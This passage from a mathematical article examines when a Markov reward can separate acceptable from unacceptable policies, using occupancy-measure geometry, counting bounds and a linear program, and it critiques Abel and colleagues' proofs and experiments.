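The reward for each state-action pair is then the number of discounted visits it gets under x minus the number it gets under y. Now take any point g in G's hull and move from x a small fraction t of the way towards g. The squared distance to y changes by

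2t·r·(g − x) + t²·|g − x|².

If r·g were less than r·x, the first term would be negative and would outweigh the second for small t, so some point of G's hull would be closer to y than x is. That is impossible, so every acceptable policy has value at least r·x = c. By the same argument at y, every unacceptable policy has value at most r·y = c − |x − y|², which is less than c.

### All policies acceptable except one

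Every optimal realisation is also a threshold realisation, but Abel and colleagues show in Proposition 3.1 that the converse is false. In their example, the designer accepts every policy in the two-state environment except the one that always takes a2, so G = {π11, π12, π21} and B = {π22}. The earlier reward of 1 for a1 and 0 for a2 gives the acceptable policies values of 10, 5.26 and 4.74 and π22 a value of 0, so any threshold c above 0 and up to 4.74 separates the two sets.

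No reward makes all three acceptable policies optimal and excludes π22. Together they visit all four state-action pairs, so π22 fails the visited-pair test. The values show the same thing. Each policy's value is one term for its action in s0 plus one term for its action in s1, so under every reward

V11 + V22 = V12 + V21.

If V11, V12 and V21 all equal the optimal value, V22 has to equal it too.

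The construction in the proof of Proposition 2 gives a different reward for this specification. The point of G's hull nearest to π22 is a mixture of π12 and π21, with weights of about 45% and 55%. Subtracting π22's occupancy measure from that point gives a reward of 2.36 for a1 and −2.36 for a2 in s0, and 2.62 for a1 and −2.62 for a2 in s1. Under this reward, the values are 24.8 for π11, 0 for both π12 and π21, and −24.8 for π22, and the threshold is 0.

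This reward also reveals a slip in Abel and colleagues' proof. They claim that any reward giving π12 and π21 equal values must give π22 the same value, but here π12 and π21 have equal values and π22's is far lower. The claim is true if π11 must also have the same value as π12 and π21, which an optimal realisation requires, so the proposition still holds. They also claim in the proof that every acceptable policy's value is at least half the maximum. At γ = 0.9, half the maximum is 5, but π21's value is only 4.74 because s1 gets slightly less than half of the discounted visits. A slightly larger ε than theirs fixes this.

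### Each action in exactly one state

Abel and colleagues' best-known example accepts π12 and π21 and rejects π11 and π22. They compare it to XOR, the logical function that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. It has no optimal realisation, as the visited-pair test shows, and a threshold doesn't help. Written out in full,

V12 + V21 = 5.26·[r(s0,a1) + r(s0,a2)] + 4.74·[r(s1,a1) + r(s1,a2)] = V11 + V22.

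A threshold realisation would need the sum on the left to be at least 2c and the sum on the right to be less than 2c.

The acceptable policies are at two opposite corners of the rectangle and the unacceptable ones are at the other two. The convex hull of each set is a diagonal. The diagonals cross at the centre, which is the equal-weight average of each pair and the occupancy measure of the policy that tosses a fair coin in each state.

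So under any reward, the better of the two unacceptable policies is worth at least as much as the worse of the two acceptable ones. Any single reward and threshold must therefore misclassify at least one of the four policies. A reward of 1 for a1 and a threshold of 4 misclassifies only π11, which it wrongly accepts.

The same addition rules out a reward for a task stated in terms of histories. Abel and colleagues consider the four possible two-step histories and require the two that use both actions to have higher returns than the two that repeat an action. No reward can meet this requirement, because under any reward the returns of the first two histories add up to the same total as the returns of the other two. According to Miura, such cases can be seen as violating the independence axiom of expected utility theory.

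### Changing the transitions or the discount factor

Abel and colleagues' Proposition 4.2 covers a designer who can choose either the transition probabilities or γ along with the reward. Neither option works for the XOR-like task. They assert this without deriving it, but it can be proved from the geometry.

Suppose first that one of the four policies never visits one of the two states. It then has the same occupancy measure as the policy that differs from it only in that state. The designer accepts exactly one of any two policies that differ in a single state, so the specification is inconsistent and the hulls meet. This includes the case γ = 0, in which only the first action counts.

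Now suppose that every policy visits both states. The four policies then have four different occupancy measures, which are the corners of a two-dimensional polytope, so the polytope is a quadrilateral. Neither π11 nor π12 ever takes a2 in s0, so their occupancy measures lie on the edge where ρ(s0,a2) = 0. Likewise, any two policies that differ in only one state share an edge. The two acceptable policies differ in both states, so they are at opposite corners, and so are the two unacceptable ones. The line segments joining each pair are therefore the diagonals of a convex quadrilateral, which cross.

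They need not cross in the middle. Suppose a1 always moves the agent to the other state, but a2 does so only half the time and otherwise leaves it where it is. At γ = 0.9, discounted visits to s0 now number 5.26 under π11, 3.79 under π12, 6.90 under π21 and 5.50 under π22. The polytope is no longer a rectangle, and the plain sums of values no longer agree. But for every reward,

0.476·V12 + 0.524·V21 = 0.343·V11 + 0.657·V22,

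up to rounding. This is just as bad for the designer, since the left side would have to be at least c and the right side less than c. The policy at the crossing point takes a1 with probability 0.33 in s0 and 0.35 in s1.

Abel and colleagues add that such examples probably exist whenever there are at least two states and two actions. This follows from the argument above. We can pick two states and two actions, fix an action in every other state, and accept only the two policies that take different actions in the two chosen states. The four policies that combine the chosen actions in those states then either form a quadrilateral or include two with the same occupancy measure.

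Other failures depend on the transitions. Suppose the agent cycles through three states, from s0 to s1 to s2 and back to s0, whatever action it takes. Policies are named by their actions in that order, so 112 takes a1 in s0 and s1 and a2 in s2. The designer accepts 111 and 222, rejects 112 and 221, and leaves the other four deterministic policies unsorted. How often the agent visits each state doesn't depend on the policy, so V111 + V222 = V112 + V221 and no threshold can separate the accepted policies from the rejected ones.

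Suppose a single transition changes, so that taking a2 in s2 leads to s1 instead of s0. An agent that takes a2 in s2 now visits s0 only once, at the start. Let the reward in s0 be 1 for a1 and −1 for a2, the reward in s1 be −1 for a1 and 1 for a2, and the reward in s2 be 0 for both actions. At γ = 0.9, the acceptable policies 111 and 222 have values 0.37 and 3.74, and the unacceptable policies 112 and 221 have values −3.74 and −0.37, so a threshold of 0 separates them. This works even though the reward doesn't depend on the action in s2, because that action now changes how the agent divides its visits between s0 and s1.

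### How to prove that no reward exists

A reward and a threshold are easy to check: compute the values and compare them with c. Proposition 2 provides an equally simple check for failure. If the finite sets G and B have no threshold realisation, there are non-negative weights λᵢ on the acceptable policies and μⱼ on the unacceptable ones, each set adding up to 1, such that

Σᵢ λᵢ·ρᵢ = Σⱼ μⱼ·ρⱼ.

The recovery formula turns this common point into a single randomised policy. Its value would have to be at least c because it is an average of acceptable policies, but also below c because it is an average of unacceptable ones, which is impossible. Readers can verify that the task is inexpressible by computing the two averages and checking that they agree. The linear program used to search for a separating reward can also find the weights for these averages.

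The designer may not have put the policy at the common point in either set. If G and B contain only deterministic policies and the specification is consistent, that policy must be stochastic, because deterministic policies are at corners of the polytope. For the same reason, each set must contribute at least two policies. A threshold realisation therefore always exists if a consistent specification of deterministic policies has only one acceptable policy or only one unacceptable one. The XOR-like case, with two policies in each set, is the smallest in which no threshold realisation exists.

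Proposition 2 applies unchanged when G or B includes policies with memory. This follows from a standard result, used in *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018), that every policy, including one that uses the whole history, has the same occupancy measure as some randomised policy that depends only on the current state.

*Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning* (2026) uses the same polytope and recovery formula for decision problems that end after a fixed number of steps. It also covers rewards that are weighted sums of a fixed list of features, such as distance travelled or energy used. Each policy becomes a shorter vector, with one expected total per feature. The proof of Proposition 2 still works, but now the hulls of these shorter vectors must not meet. This is stricter because different occupancy measures can have the same feature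 totals. If the only features are visits to s0 and visits to s1, all four policies in the original two-state environment have the same feature totals, (5.26, 4.74), so no reward of this kind can separate any of them.

### How many policies a proof of failure needs

If no reward and threshold can separate the acceptable policies from the unacceptable ones, a small number of those policies is enough to prove it, however many the specification involves. This follows from a theorem that Paul Kirchberger proved in 1902. Hochstättler, Keip and Knauer (2021), in *Kirchberger's Theorem for Complexes of Oriented Matroids*, illustrate it with black and white sheep in a meadow. If a straight fence can separate the black sheep from the white in every group of four, then one straight fence can separate the whole flock. In n dimensions, the same is true for groups of n + 2 points.

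The occupancy polytope has dimension at most |S|(|A| − 1), so if a finite specification has no threshold realisation, some group of at most

|S|(|A| − 1) + 2

of its policies already has none. In the two-state environment this number is four, and the XOR-like case needs all four. With ten states and four actions it is 32, out of about a million deterministic policies.

The proof removes policies from a certificate one at a time. Let n be the dimension of the polytope, and write the certificate as

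Σᵢ λᵢ·ρᵢ − Σⱼ μⱼ·ρⱼ = 0, with Σᵢ λᵢ − Σⱼ μⱼ = 0,

using only policies with positive weight. This amounts to n + 1 independent linear equations for the weights. If there are more than n + 2 policies, the equations have at least two independent solutions, so there is another solution that isn't a multiple of the first. Subtract a growing multiple of it from the first until some weight reaches zero, reversing its sign if necessary so that at least one weight shrinks. No weight has changed sign, so after rescaling, the result is a certificate with at least one policy fewer. Repeat this until at most n + 2 remain.

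Checking fewer than n + 2 points at a time is not enough in general. Hochstättler and colleagues explain why with Radon's theorem, by which one can always divide n + 2 points into two groups whose hulls meet, but a hyperplane can separate n + 1 points in general position however they are divided. In the rectangle, for example, a line can separate any three corners however they are divided, so a designer who checked only three policies at a time would never discover that the XOR-like task is inexpressible.

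Kirchberger's theorem bounds the length of the proof, but it is not much use for finding the right group, because there are far too many groups of 32 among a million policies to try them all.

### Sorting randomised policies

If the designer also sorts randomised policies, as Miura allows, consistency rules out fewer failures, because the occupancy measure of a randomised policy need not be a corner of the polytope. Suppose the designer accepts π12 and π21 and rejects only the policy that tosses a fair coin in each state. All three occupancy measures are different, but the third is the average of the first two, so no reward and threshold can separate the rejected policy from the accepted ones.

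A threshold also can't separate an acceptable policy from unacceptable ones when it is an average of them. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a designer might accept the even mixture of the three throws and reject the three policies that always make the same throw. Requiring the acceptable policy to be optimal doesn't separate them either.

If the designer classifies every occupancy measure in the polytope, both classes must be convex, meaning that any average of measures in one class stays in that class. Some reasonable requirements break this rule. For example, a designer who wants predictable behaviour might accept all deterministic policies and reject any policy that randomises in a state it visits. The convex hull of the deterministic policies' occupancy measures is the whole polytope, so any reward and threshold that accept all deterministic policies also accept every other policy.

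Requiring an agent to stay close to some reference behaviour causes a similar problem. Milosevic and Scherf give an example in a five-by-five grid, where the agent must imitate an initial policy to within 0.1 bits of Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The policies that satisfy this limit form a convex set with a curved boundary. If two convex sets together fill a polytope, the boundary between them must be flat. The policies that violate the limit therefore do not form a convex set, and no single reward and threshold can express the limit.

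### Disjoint hulls are not always enough

Once randomised policies are included, G and B can be infinite, and Proposition 2 as stated no longer holds. The following counterexample uses the original two-state environment. The designer accepts a policy if it

- always takes a1 in s0, and
- takes a1 with probability at least one half in s1,

and rejects every other policy.

As before, let p be the discounted number of times the agent takes a2 in s0, and q the discounted number of times it takes a2 in s1. The acceptable policies are those with p = 0 and q at most 2.37, which form the lower half of the rectangle's left edge. Both this set and the set of unacceptable policies are convex. If either of two unacceptable policies has a positive p, so does any mixture that gives both some weight. If both have p = 0, then both have q above 2.37, and so does any mixture. Each set is therefore its own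 convex hull, and the two hulls have no point in common.

But no reward and threshold separate them. The value of a policy has the form k + u·p + v·q, where k is the value of π11. Along the left edge, where p is 0, the value must be at least c up to q = 2.37 and less than c beyond it. So v is negative, and π11, which has q = 0, has a value strictly above c. A policy that always takes a1 in s1 and takes a2 in s0 with a very small probability η is unacceptable, and its value is k + 5.26·η·u. As η shrinks, this value approaches k, so for small enough η the policy passes the threshold.

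A large penalty for a2 in s0 makes the error smaller but cannot remove it. Suppose the reward is −1,000 for a2 in s0, −1 for a2 in s1 and 0 otherwise, with a threshold of −2.37. A policy that takes a2 in s0 with probability 0.0004 and never takes a2 in s1 has value −2.1, so it passes. If the penalty were a million, such a policy would still pass with a probability of 0.0000004 of taking a2 in s0.

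A designer could not discover this failure by testing examples. Any finite selection of acceptable and unacceptable policies has disjoint hulls, so by Proposition 2 some reward and threshold sort that selection correctly, even though no reward and threshold separate the full infinite sets.

### A rule with two stages

The specification is easy to express with two rewards used in order. The first gives −1 for each use of a2 in s0, and the second gives −1 for each use in s1. The rule rejects any policy whose value under the first reward is below 0, then accepts the remaining policies whose value under the second is at least −2.37. This rule is called lexicographic because the second reward matters only for policies that pass the first test.

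If the hulls are disjoint, a rule of this kind always exists. *Total order compatible with addition on commutative semigroups* (2022) proves that for any convex set and any point outside it, there is a lexicographic order based on linear functions that puts the whole set above the point. The set of all differences g − b, where g is in G's hull and b is in B's hull, is convex, and it does not contain the origin because the hulls do not meet. So there is a list of at most |S|(|A| − 1) rewards that, compared lexicographically, ranks every acceptable policy above every unacceptable one.

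The proof finds a hyperplane through the origin with no difference on its negative side. This handles the differences strictly on the positive side. The differences on the hyperplane form a convex set with one dimension fewer, and the proof repeats the step on that set. In the example, the first step handles every comparison with a policy that has a positive p, and the second handles the comparisons along the left edge.

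*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) builds on Hausner's 1954 theorem about lexicographic orders in rational choice. Expected utility theory derives a single number for each option from a few axioms about preferences. One of them, continuity, requires that if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. Hausner showed that without this axiom, utilities become vectors compared lexicographically.

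The two-stage ranking puts π11 first, then π12, then π21. It violates continuity because no lottery between π11 and π21 is exactly as good as π12. Any lottery that gives π21 a positive probability sometimes uses a2 in s0, so it ranks below π12. A lottery that gives π21 zero probability is just π11, which ranks above π12.

Shakerinava and colleagues derive two-dimensional utilities from an axiom they call Safety First. Under this axiom, there is an outcome so bad that any lottery with a chance of it, however small, is worse than every safe lottery. In the example, that outcome is taking a2 in s0. They also mention using two-dimensional utilities for an agent whose first priority is reaching a goal and whose second is saving time.

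### Closed hulls and borderline policies

The proof of Proposition 2 uses finiteness only to ensure that the hulls are closed (they contain their boundary points), so that a closest pair of points exists. In the counterexample, B's hull is not closed. Unacceptable policies come arbitrarily close to the acceptable policy π11, so the distance between the hulls is zero, but no pair of points attains it.

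The theorem therefore holds again if we add the boundary points to each hull and require that these closed hulls do not meet. The closed hulls are bounded because the polytope is, so the proof works as before. The resulting reward gives every acceptable policy a value of at least c and every unacceptable policy a value of at most c − δ, for some fixed δ > 0. Conversely, if a reward leaves such a gap, the closed hulls do not meet, because averages and limits of policies satisfy the same inequalities.

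If G and B are closed sets of occupancy measures, their hulls are also closed, and it is enough that the hulls do not meet. *How Hard is it to be a Star?* (2025) states the corresponding fact for closed and bounded convex sets, along with a version of Kirchberger's theorem for closed and bounded sets that may be infinite. It also proves that if polynomial inequalities define the sets, checking separability is as hard as deciding whether a statement built from such inequalities holds for all real numbers, which can be very hard.

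The condition on closed hulls is sufficient for a threshold realisation but not necessary. Suppose the designer accepts every policy that takes a1 in s0 with probability at least one half, and no others. A reward of −1 for a2 in s0 and a threshold of −2.63 sort all policies correctly. But unacceptable policies come arbitrarily close to the acceptable ones that take a1 exactly half the time, so the closed hulls meet and there is no gap.

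If a specification sorts every policy in the polytope and neither class is empty, there can be no gap between the values of the two classes. The value changes continuously between an acceptable policy and an unacceptable one, so some policies would have values inside the gap and belong to neither class. A designer who wants a gap must leave some borderline policies unsorted.

Doing so also makes the two sets in the counterexample separable. The acceptable policies stay the same, but the unacceptable ones are now only those that take a2 in s0 with probability at least 1%, or a2 in s1 with probability at least 51%. With a reward of −46 for a2 in s0, −1 for a2 in s1 and 0 otherwise, acceptable policies have values between −2.37 and 0. Either kind of unacceptable policy has a value of at most about −2.42, so a threshold of −2.4 separates the two sets.

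## How many specifications can a single reward realise?

In the two-state environment there are four deterministic policies, so a designer can choose the acceptable set G in 15 ways, leaving out the empty set. If B contains all the other policies, the two criteria sort the 15 specifications as follows:

| Acceptable policies | Specifications | With an optimal realisation | With a threshold realisation |
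|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Two that differ in one state | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Two that differ in both states | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Three | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| All four | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 15 | 9 | 13 |

The nine sets with an optimal realisation are the faces of the rectangle: its four corners, its four edges and the rectangle itself. A threshold can also exclude a single corner, which adds the four sets of three policies. Only the two diagonals cannot be realised under either reading. One is the XOR-like task, and the other accepts the two policies that repeat the same action.

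A success rate of 13 out of 15 is misleadingly high. In larger environments almost every specification fails.

### Policies as strings of bits

The easiest environments to count are those where actions don't affect which states occur. Let x(s) be the discounted number of visits to state s, which is then the same for every policy, and suppose that it is positive for every state and that there are two actions. Describe a deterministic policy by one bit per state, with b(s) = 0 for a1 and b(s) = 1 for a2. Its value is

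k + Σₛ w(s)·b(s), where w(s) = x(s)·[r(s,a2) − r(s,a1)]

and k is the value of always taking a1. The designer can give each weight w(s) any value by choosing the rewards. A threshold therefore accepts a policy exactly when a weighted sum of its bits is large enough.

A rule of this kind is a linear threshold function, the same kind of function that a single artificial neuron with a hard cut-off computes. AND, OR and majority vote are linear threshold functions, but XOR is not. Mathematicians have counted these functions exactly for small numbers of bits, which gives the number of threshold realisations. For optimal realisations, the designer picks a non-empty set of permitted actions in each state. With two actions there are three such sets per state, so there are 3^|S| optimal realisations.

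| States | Complete specifications | With an optimal realisation | With a threshold realisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 15 | 9 | 13 |
| 3 | 255 | 27 | 103 |
| 4 | 65,535 | 81 | 1,881 |
| 5 | 4,294,967,295 | 243 | 94,571 |

The share with a threshold realisation falls from 87% with two states to 40% with three, 2.9% with four and 0.002% with five.

Some of the failures are ordinary tasks. Suppose a robot repeatedly passes four shelves of red boxes, red lids, blue boxes and blue lids, and at each shelf it either takes an item or moves on. The designer accepts any policy that collects a box and a lid of the same colour. "Red box and red lid" and "blue box and blue lid" are therefore acceptable, while "red box and blue lid" and "blue box and red lid" are not. Under any Markov reward, these two acceptable policies have the same total value as the two unacceptable ones, so no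 threshold can put both acceptable policies above both unacceptable ones.

### An upper bound for any environment

In general, actions do affect which states occur, and the exact number depends on the transitions. But there is an upper bound that depends only on the number of policies and the dimension of the polytope. Thomas Cover popularised it in a 1965 paper on pattern recognition: a hyperplane can split N points in d dimensions in at most

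2·[C(N−1,0) + C(N−1,1) + … + C(N−1,d)]

ways, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. For the rectangle, N = 4 and d = 2, so the bound is 2·(1 + 3 + 3) = 14. These are the 13 specifications in the table plus the split that accepts nothing.

The bound comes from adding the points one at a time. Every split of the existing points extends to a new point in at least one way. It extends in both ways only if some hyperplane that makes the split also passes through the new point, because a slight shift then puts the point on either side. Hyperplanes through a fixed point have one degree of freedom fewer, and can make no more splits than hyperplanes in d − 1 dimensions. So if f(N,d) is the largest possible number of splits,

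f(N+1,d) ≤ f(N,d) + f(N,d−1).

Starting from f(1,d) = f(N,0) = 2, this gives the formula.

With four states and three actions, the default size in an experiment discussed below, there are 81 deterministic policies and the polytope has dimension at most 8. The bound is about 6.5 × 10¹⁰ splits out of a possible 2⁸¹ (about 2.4 × 10²⁴), so a threshold can realise at most about 3 in every 10¹⁴ complete specifications.

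The share is so small because the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states, while the dimension grows only linearly. The bound equals half of all splits when there are N = 2(d + 1) points in d dimensions. In 8 dimensions, that is 18 points, far fewer than the 81 policies. With ten states and four actions, it is 62 points, but there are about a million policies.

The true number is smaller still, because points attain the bound only if they are in general position, meaning that no d + 1 of them lie on one hyperplane. Occupancy measures are far from general position. For any given state and action, 54 of the 81 policies never take that action in that state, so their occupancy measures all lie on the hyperplane where that entry is zero. In the table's environment with four states and two actions, Cover's formula gives a bound of 3,882 splits, but the true number is 1,882,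 including the split that accepts no policies.

Optimal realisations are rarer again. If every policy visits every state, each one corresponds to a menu for each state, so their number is

(2^|A| − 1)^|S|.

With four states and three actions, this is 7⁴ = 2,401.

### When every consistent specification succeeds

There are also environments in which no consistent specification fails. The reasoning behind Radon's theorem gives an exact condition: **every consistent specification of deterministic policies has a threshold realisation exactly when the distinct occupancy measures of those policies are affinely independent.**

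Points ρᵢ are affinely independent if the only weights wᵢ with Σᵢ wᵢ = 0 and Σᵢ wᵢ·ρᵢ = 0 are all zero. If other such weights exist, one specification accepts the policies with positive weights and rejects those with negative weights. Moving the negative terms to the other side and rescaling shows that a weighted average of accepted policies equals a weighted average of rejected ones, so the hulls meet and no threshold can separate them. Conversely, if the hulls of some consistent specification meet, subtracting one average from the other gives weights that satisfy both equations and are not all zero.

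The condition is the same for optimal realisations. Affinely independent points are the corners of a simplex, which generalises the triangle and the tetrahedron to any dimension. Any set of those corners is the full set of corners of some face.

We can check the condition by counting. If the agent can reach R of the states, the polytope has dimension R(|A| − 1), so the distinct occupancy measures are affinely independent exactly when there are R(|A| − 1) + 1 of them. A single decision meets the condition. For example, the three policies in rock-paper-scissors form a triangle.

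The three-state tree passes too, although the agent makes decisions in more than one state. It has eight deterministic policies but only four distinct occupancy measures, which form a tetrahedron. Of its 255 complete specifications, only 15 are consistent, and all 15 have an optimal realisation. Choosing one branch makes the decision on the other branch irrelevant, so the agent never has two decisions to combine freely.

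If every policy visits every state, however, there are |A|^|S| distinct occupancy measures. With at least two states and two actions, this is more than |S|(|A| − 1) + 1, so there is a consistent specification that no single reward can realise.

### "There exist" or "for any"

These counts help settle how general the best-known negative result is. In Theorem 4.1, Abel and colleagues state that for some pairs of an environment and a set of acceptable policies, no Markov reward realises the set. One example is enough to prove this, and they use the XOR-like task. Abel, Dabney and colleagues use the same wording in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*.

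Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, restate the theorem informally in a stronger form. They write that for *any* finite environment there is a set of acceptable policies that no Markov reward expresses. They count a set as expressed if every good policy has a higher value than every bad one, which is the threshold reading. They use this claim to illustrate the limits of Markov rewards as a language, where a reward is a piece of syntax and its meaning is the preference over policies that it expresses.

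The stronger form is false for environments with one state. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the designer can choose G in seven ways. For each choice, a reward of 1 for accepted throws and 0 for the others realises G under both readings. The stronger form is also false when there is only one action, because then there is only one policy.

The stronger form is true whenever there are at least two states and two actions, because the XOR-like construction works in any two states. But in some environments, such as the tree, all the failures come from inconsistent specifications. If we exclude those specifications, as Miura does, the claim no longer holds for these environments. None of this affects Abel and Ho's broader point that Markov rewards have limited expressive power.

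### Random specifications in small environments

Abel and colleagues also used sampling to estimate how often a single reward can realise a specification. For each data point, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies and ran an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or establishes that there is none. They did this for both readings. By default, the environment had four states, three actions, γ = 0.95 and randomly generated transition probabilities.

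They varied six factors, one at a time:

- the number of actions
- the number of states, from two to six
- the discount factor
- the number of acceptable policies, from one to five
- the entropy of the transitions, from fully deterministic to uniformly random
- the "spread" of the acceptable policies, or how much they differ from one another.

To control the spread, they drew one reference policy at random and made each further policy by tossing a biased coin in every state. If the coin landed heads, they replaced the reference policy's action in that state with a random one.

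They plot the fraction of expressible sets with 95% confidence intervals. It was below one in nearly all cases and fell as the number of acceptable policies grew. It also fell as those policies became more spread out, which they call perhaps the most striking trend. More sets had a threshold realisation than an optimal one, with "clear separation" between the two. They caution that the trends probably depend on the environments they chose.

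Their appendix says that each random set contains two policies unless stated otherwise, but also that they first drew a size between 1 and the number of deterministic policies, which is 81 by default. Suppose that every policy visits every state. With pairs, the expected success rate is 10% for both optimal and threshold realisations, as the next calculation shows. With a fresh size between 1 and 81 for each set, it is about 2.6% for optimal realisations and 4% for threshold ones, and almost all the successes come from extreme sizes, such as sets with a single policy or with all 81.

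### What the geometry predicts for pairs

Suppose G contains exactly two policies, B contains all the others, and every policy visits every state. Then a realisation of either kind exists exactly when the two acceptable policies differ in only one state.

Suppose the two acceptable policies have a threshold realisation and one has a lower value than the other. The worse policy isn't optimal, so by the policy improvement theorem, changing its action in some single state raises its value. The improved policy is also above the threshold, so it must be the other acceptable policy, and the two differ in only one state. Abel and colleagues use this argument to show that single-state changes connect the acceptable policies. If the two policies have equal values instead, both are optimal, and so is any policy that combines their actions. If they differed in two or more states, some combination would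 be an unacceptable policy above the threshold. Conversely, if two policies differ in only one state, they are exactly the policies allowed by a menu with two actions in that state and one action in every other state, so they have an optimal realisation.

Each policy differs in exactly one state from |S|(|A| − 1) others, out of |A|^|S| − 1 in total. The expected success rate for random pairs is therefore

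|S|(|A| − 1) / (|A|^|S| − 1).

With four states and three actions, this is 8/80, or 10%. Changing the number of states gives:

| States (three actions) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with a realisation | 50% | 23% | 10% | 4.1% | 1.6% |

The rate is the same for every γ strictly between 0 and 1. If some policies miss some states, the rate can only be lower, and the two readings still agree on every pair.

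The formula supports the reported trend with spread. Assume that each head replaces the action with one of the three at random, possibly the same one. The second policy then differs from the reference in at most one state with probability 98% when the coin lands heads 10% of the time, 59% at 50% heads, and 11% when it always lands heads. (If it differs in no state, G contains only one policy and always succeeds.)

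The formula also supports the reported trend with size. Suppose again that every policy visits every state in the default environment. A reward can always realise a single acceptable policy, but only 10% of pairs. For sets of three, the rate is 0.13% for optimal realisations and 2.4% for threshold ones. A set of five never has an optimal realisation, because the number of policies a menu allows is a product of four numbers from 1 to 3, which 5 is not.

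The formula does not explain the "clear separation" between the two readings. The gap should be zero for pairs and about two percentage points for triples, or roughly five sets in a sample of 200. Drawing set sizes between 1 and 81 would not produce a large gap either.

One possible explanation is that the rewards in the experiment depended only on the state. The algorithm's pseudo-code refers to state-visitation distributions, although elsewhere the paper works with visits to state-action pairs. With state-only rewards, the two readings can disagree even when only two policies are acceptable. Suppose these are π21 and π22 in the earlier two-state environment, where a2 moves the agent only half the time. They make 6.90 and 5.50 discounted visits to s0, compared with 5.26 for π11 and 3.79 for π12, so a reward of 1 in s0 and a threshold of 5.4 separates them from the other two. But a state-only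 reward gives π21 and π22 equal values only if it is the same in both states, and then all four policies tie. It is unclear from the published description whether the experiment used state-only rewards.

### Random sets and real tasks

Abel and colleagues take the experiment as evidence that inexpressible tasks are not confined to "manufactured corner cases". That is true of random sets of policies, and the counts show that it has to be true of them in nearly any environment with more than a few policies. But designers don't choose sets of policies at random, so we can infer little from this about how often they will run into the problem.

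A typical random set accepts about half of the policies in no pattern, so the only way to describe it is to list its members. Designers usually start from a short description, and a reward can express some of these. With four states and three actions, the rule "never take the third action in the first state" accepts 54 of the 81 policies. There are about 2 × 10²¹ sets of 54 policies. If every policy visits every state, only 12 of these sets have an optimal realisation, and they are the ones given by forbidding one action in one state. Random sampling would practically never find one of these 12, yet such rules are among the first a designer would think of.

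No single Markov reward can realise some other tasks with short descriptions, such as going round the block in either direction. Abel and colleagues explain that whether a clockwise step is right in this task depends on whether the robot was already moving clockwise. The same problem arises whenever a designer would accept either of two quite different plans but not a mixture of them, and such requests are common. Real tasks could therefore be unrealisable much less often than random sets of policies, or still fairly often. Finding out would require a sample of tasks that designers have actually wanted, along with the states and actions available to the agent.

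The counts also assume that the designer sorts every policy, which few designers would do. Sorting fewer policies makes success much more likely. In the default environment, if a designer sorts only nine policies and their occupancy measures are affinely independent, some reward and threshold will match any way of dividing them. That reward and threshold will also sort the other 72 policies, and the designer may disagree with the result.

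## How is a separating reward computed, and at what cost?

A policy's value is r·ρ, and the designer can calculate ρ in advance, so the conditions for a threshold realisation are linear inequalities in the rewards and the threshold. For finite G and B, a linear program (a method for maximising a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities) therefore either finds a suitable reward or establishes that there is none:

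maximise m, subject to
r·ρ ≥ c + m for every policy in G,
r·ρ ≤ c − m for every policy in B,
−1 ≤ r(s,a) ≤ 1 for every state-action pair.

The |S||A| + 2 unknowns are the rewards, the threshold c and the margin m. Setting them all to 0 satisfies every constraint, so the largest m is never negative. If it is positive, r and c realise the specification. If it is 0, no reward does, because any threshold realisation of finite sets leaves a gap between the worst acceptable policy and the best unacceptable one, and moving c to the middle of that gap and shrinking the rewards if necessary would make m positive.

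### Solving a small case by hand

Suppose again that the designer accepts every policy in the two-state environment except π22. The policies π21 and π22 differ only in s1, so

V21 − V22 = 4.74·[r(s1,a1) − r(s1,a2)].

The rewards lie between −1 and 1, so the bracket is at most 2 and the difference is at most 9.47. The difference must also be at least 2m, because π21 must be at least m above the threshold and π22 at least m below it. So m is at most 4.74.

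A reward of 1 for a1 and −1 for a2 achieves this. The acceptable policies π11, π12 and π21 have values 10, 0.53 and −0.53, and π22 has value −10. The best threshold is halfway between −0.53 and −10, so c = −5.26 and m = 4.74. Other rewards do equally well. For example, lowering the reward for a1 in s0 to 0.8 leaves c and m unchanged.

The XOR-like task has no threshold realisation, so its largest margin is 0.

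By linear programming duality, the largest margin is half the distance between the convex hulls of G and B, where distance is the sum of the absolute differences between entries. In the three-of-four case, the closest points are π21 and π22. Their occupancy measures differ by 4.74 in each of two entries, so the distance is 9.47. The solver's dual solution gives the weights of the two closest points, and when the distance is 0, these weights prove that no separating reward exists.

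The margin also measures how much error the reward can tolerate. Suppose the designer has only estimates of the occupancy measures and, for each policy, the absolute errors add up to at most δ. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, each policy's estimated value is off by at most δ. A reward computed from the estimates therefore sorts every policy correctly if its margin is larger than δ.

### Why the rewards need a limit

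If r, c and m satisfy the constraints on the policies, so do 10r, 10c and 10m. Without a limit on the rewards, a positive margin could grow without bound and the program would have no maximum.

Algorithm 1, Abel and colleagues' pseudo-code for optimal realisations, omits this limit. It maximises a margin ε, returns the reward if ε is positive, and otherwise reports that none exists. A solver running it as printed would correctly find ε = 0 for an inexpressible task, but for an expressible one it would report that the problem is unbounded instead of returning a reward. The code behind their experiments presumably included some limit.

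Almost any limit works. Kim and colleagues require the rewards to be non-negative and to add up to 1. Another option is to fix the margin at 1 and accept any reward that achieves it. *Learning from Failures* (2025), which applies reward inference to language models, points out that this constant is arbitrary because rescaling the reward also rescales the margin. The choice of limit affects which reward has the largest margin, but not whether a separating reward exists.

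### Comparing only with neighbouring policies

The program has one constraint for each policy the designer sorts. With ten states and four actions, a complete specification gives 42 unknowns and about a million constraints, which is large but manageable. Twenty states would give about 1.1 × 10¹² constraints.

Abel and colleagues avoid this by comparing G only with its "fringe", the policies outside G that differ from some policy in G in exactly one state. Suppose a reward and threshold put every policy in G at or above c + m and every fringe policy at or below c − m, with m > 0. Then every other unacceptable policy is also at or below c − m.

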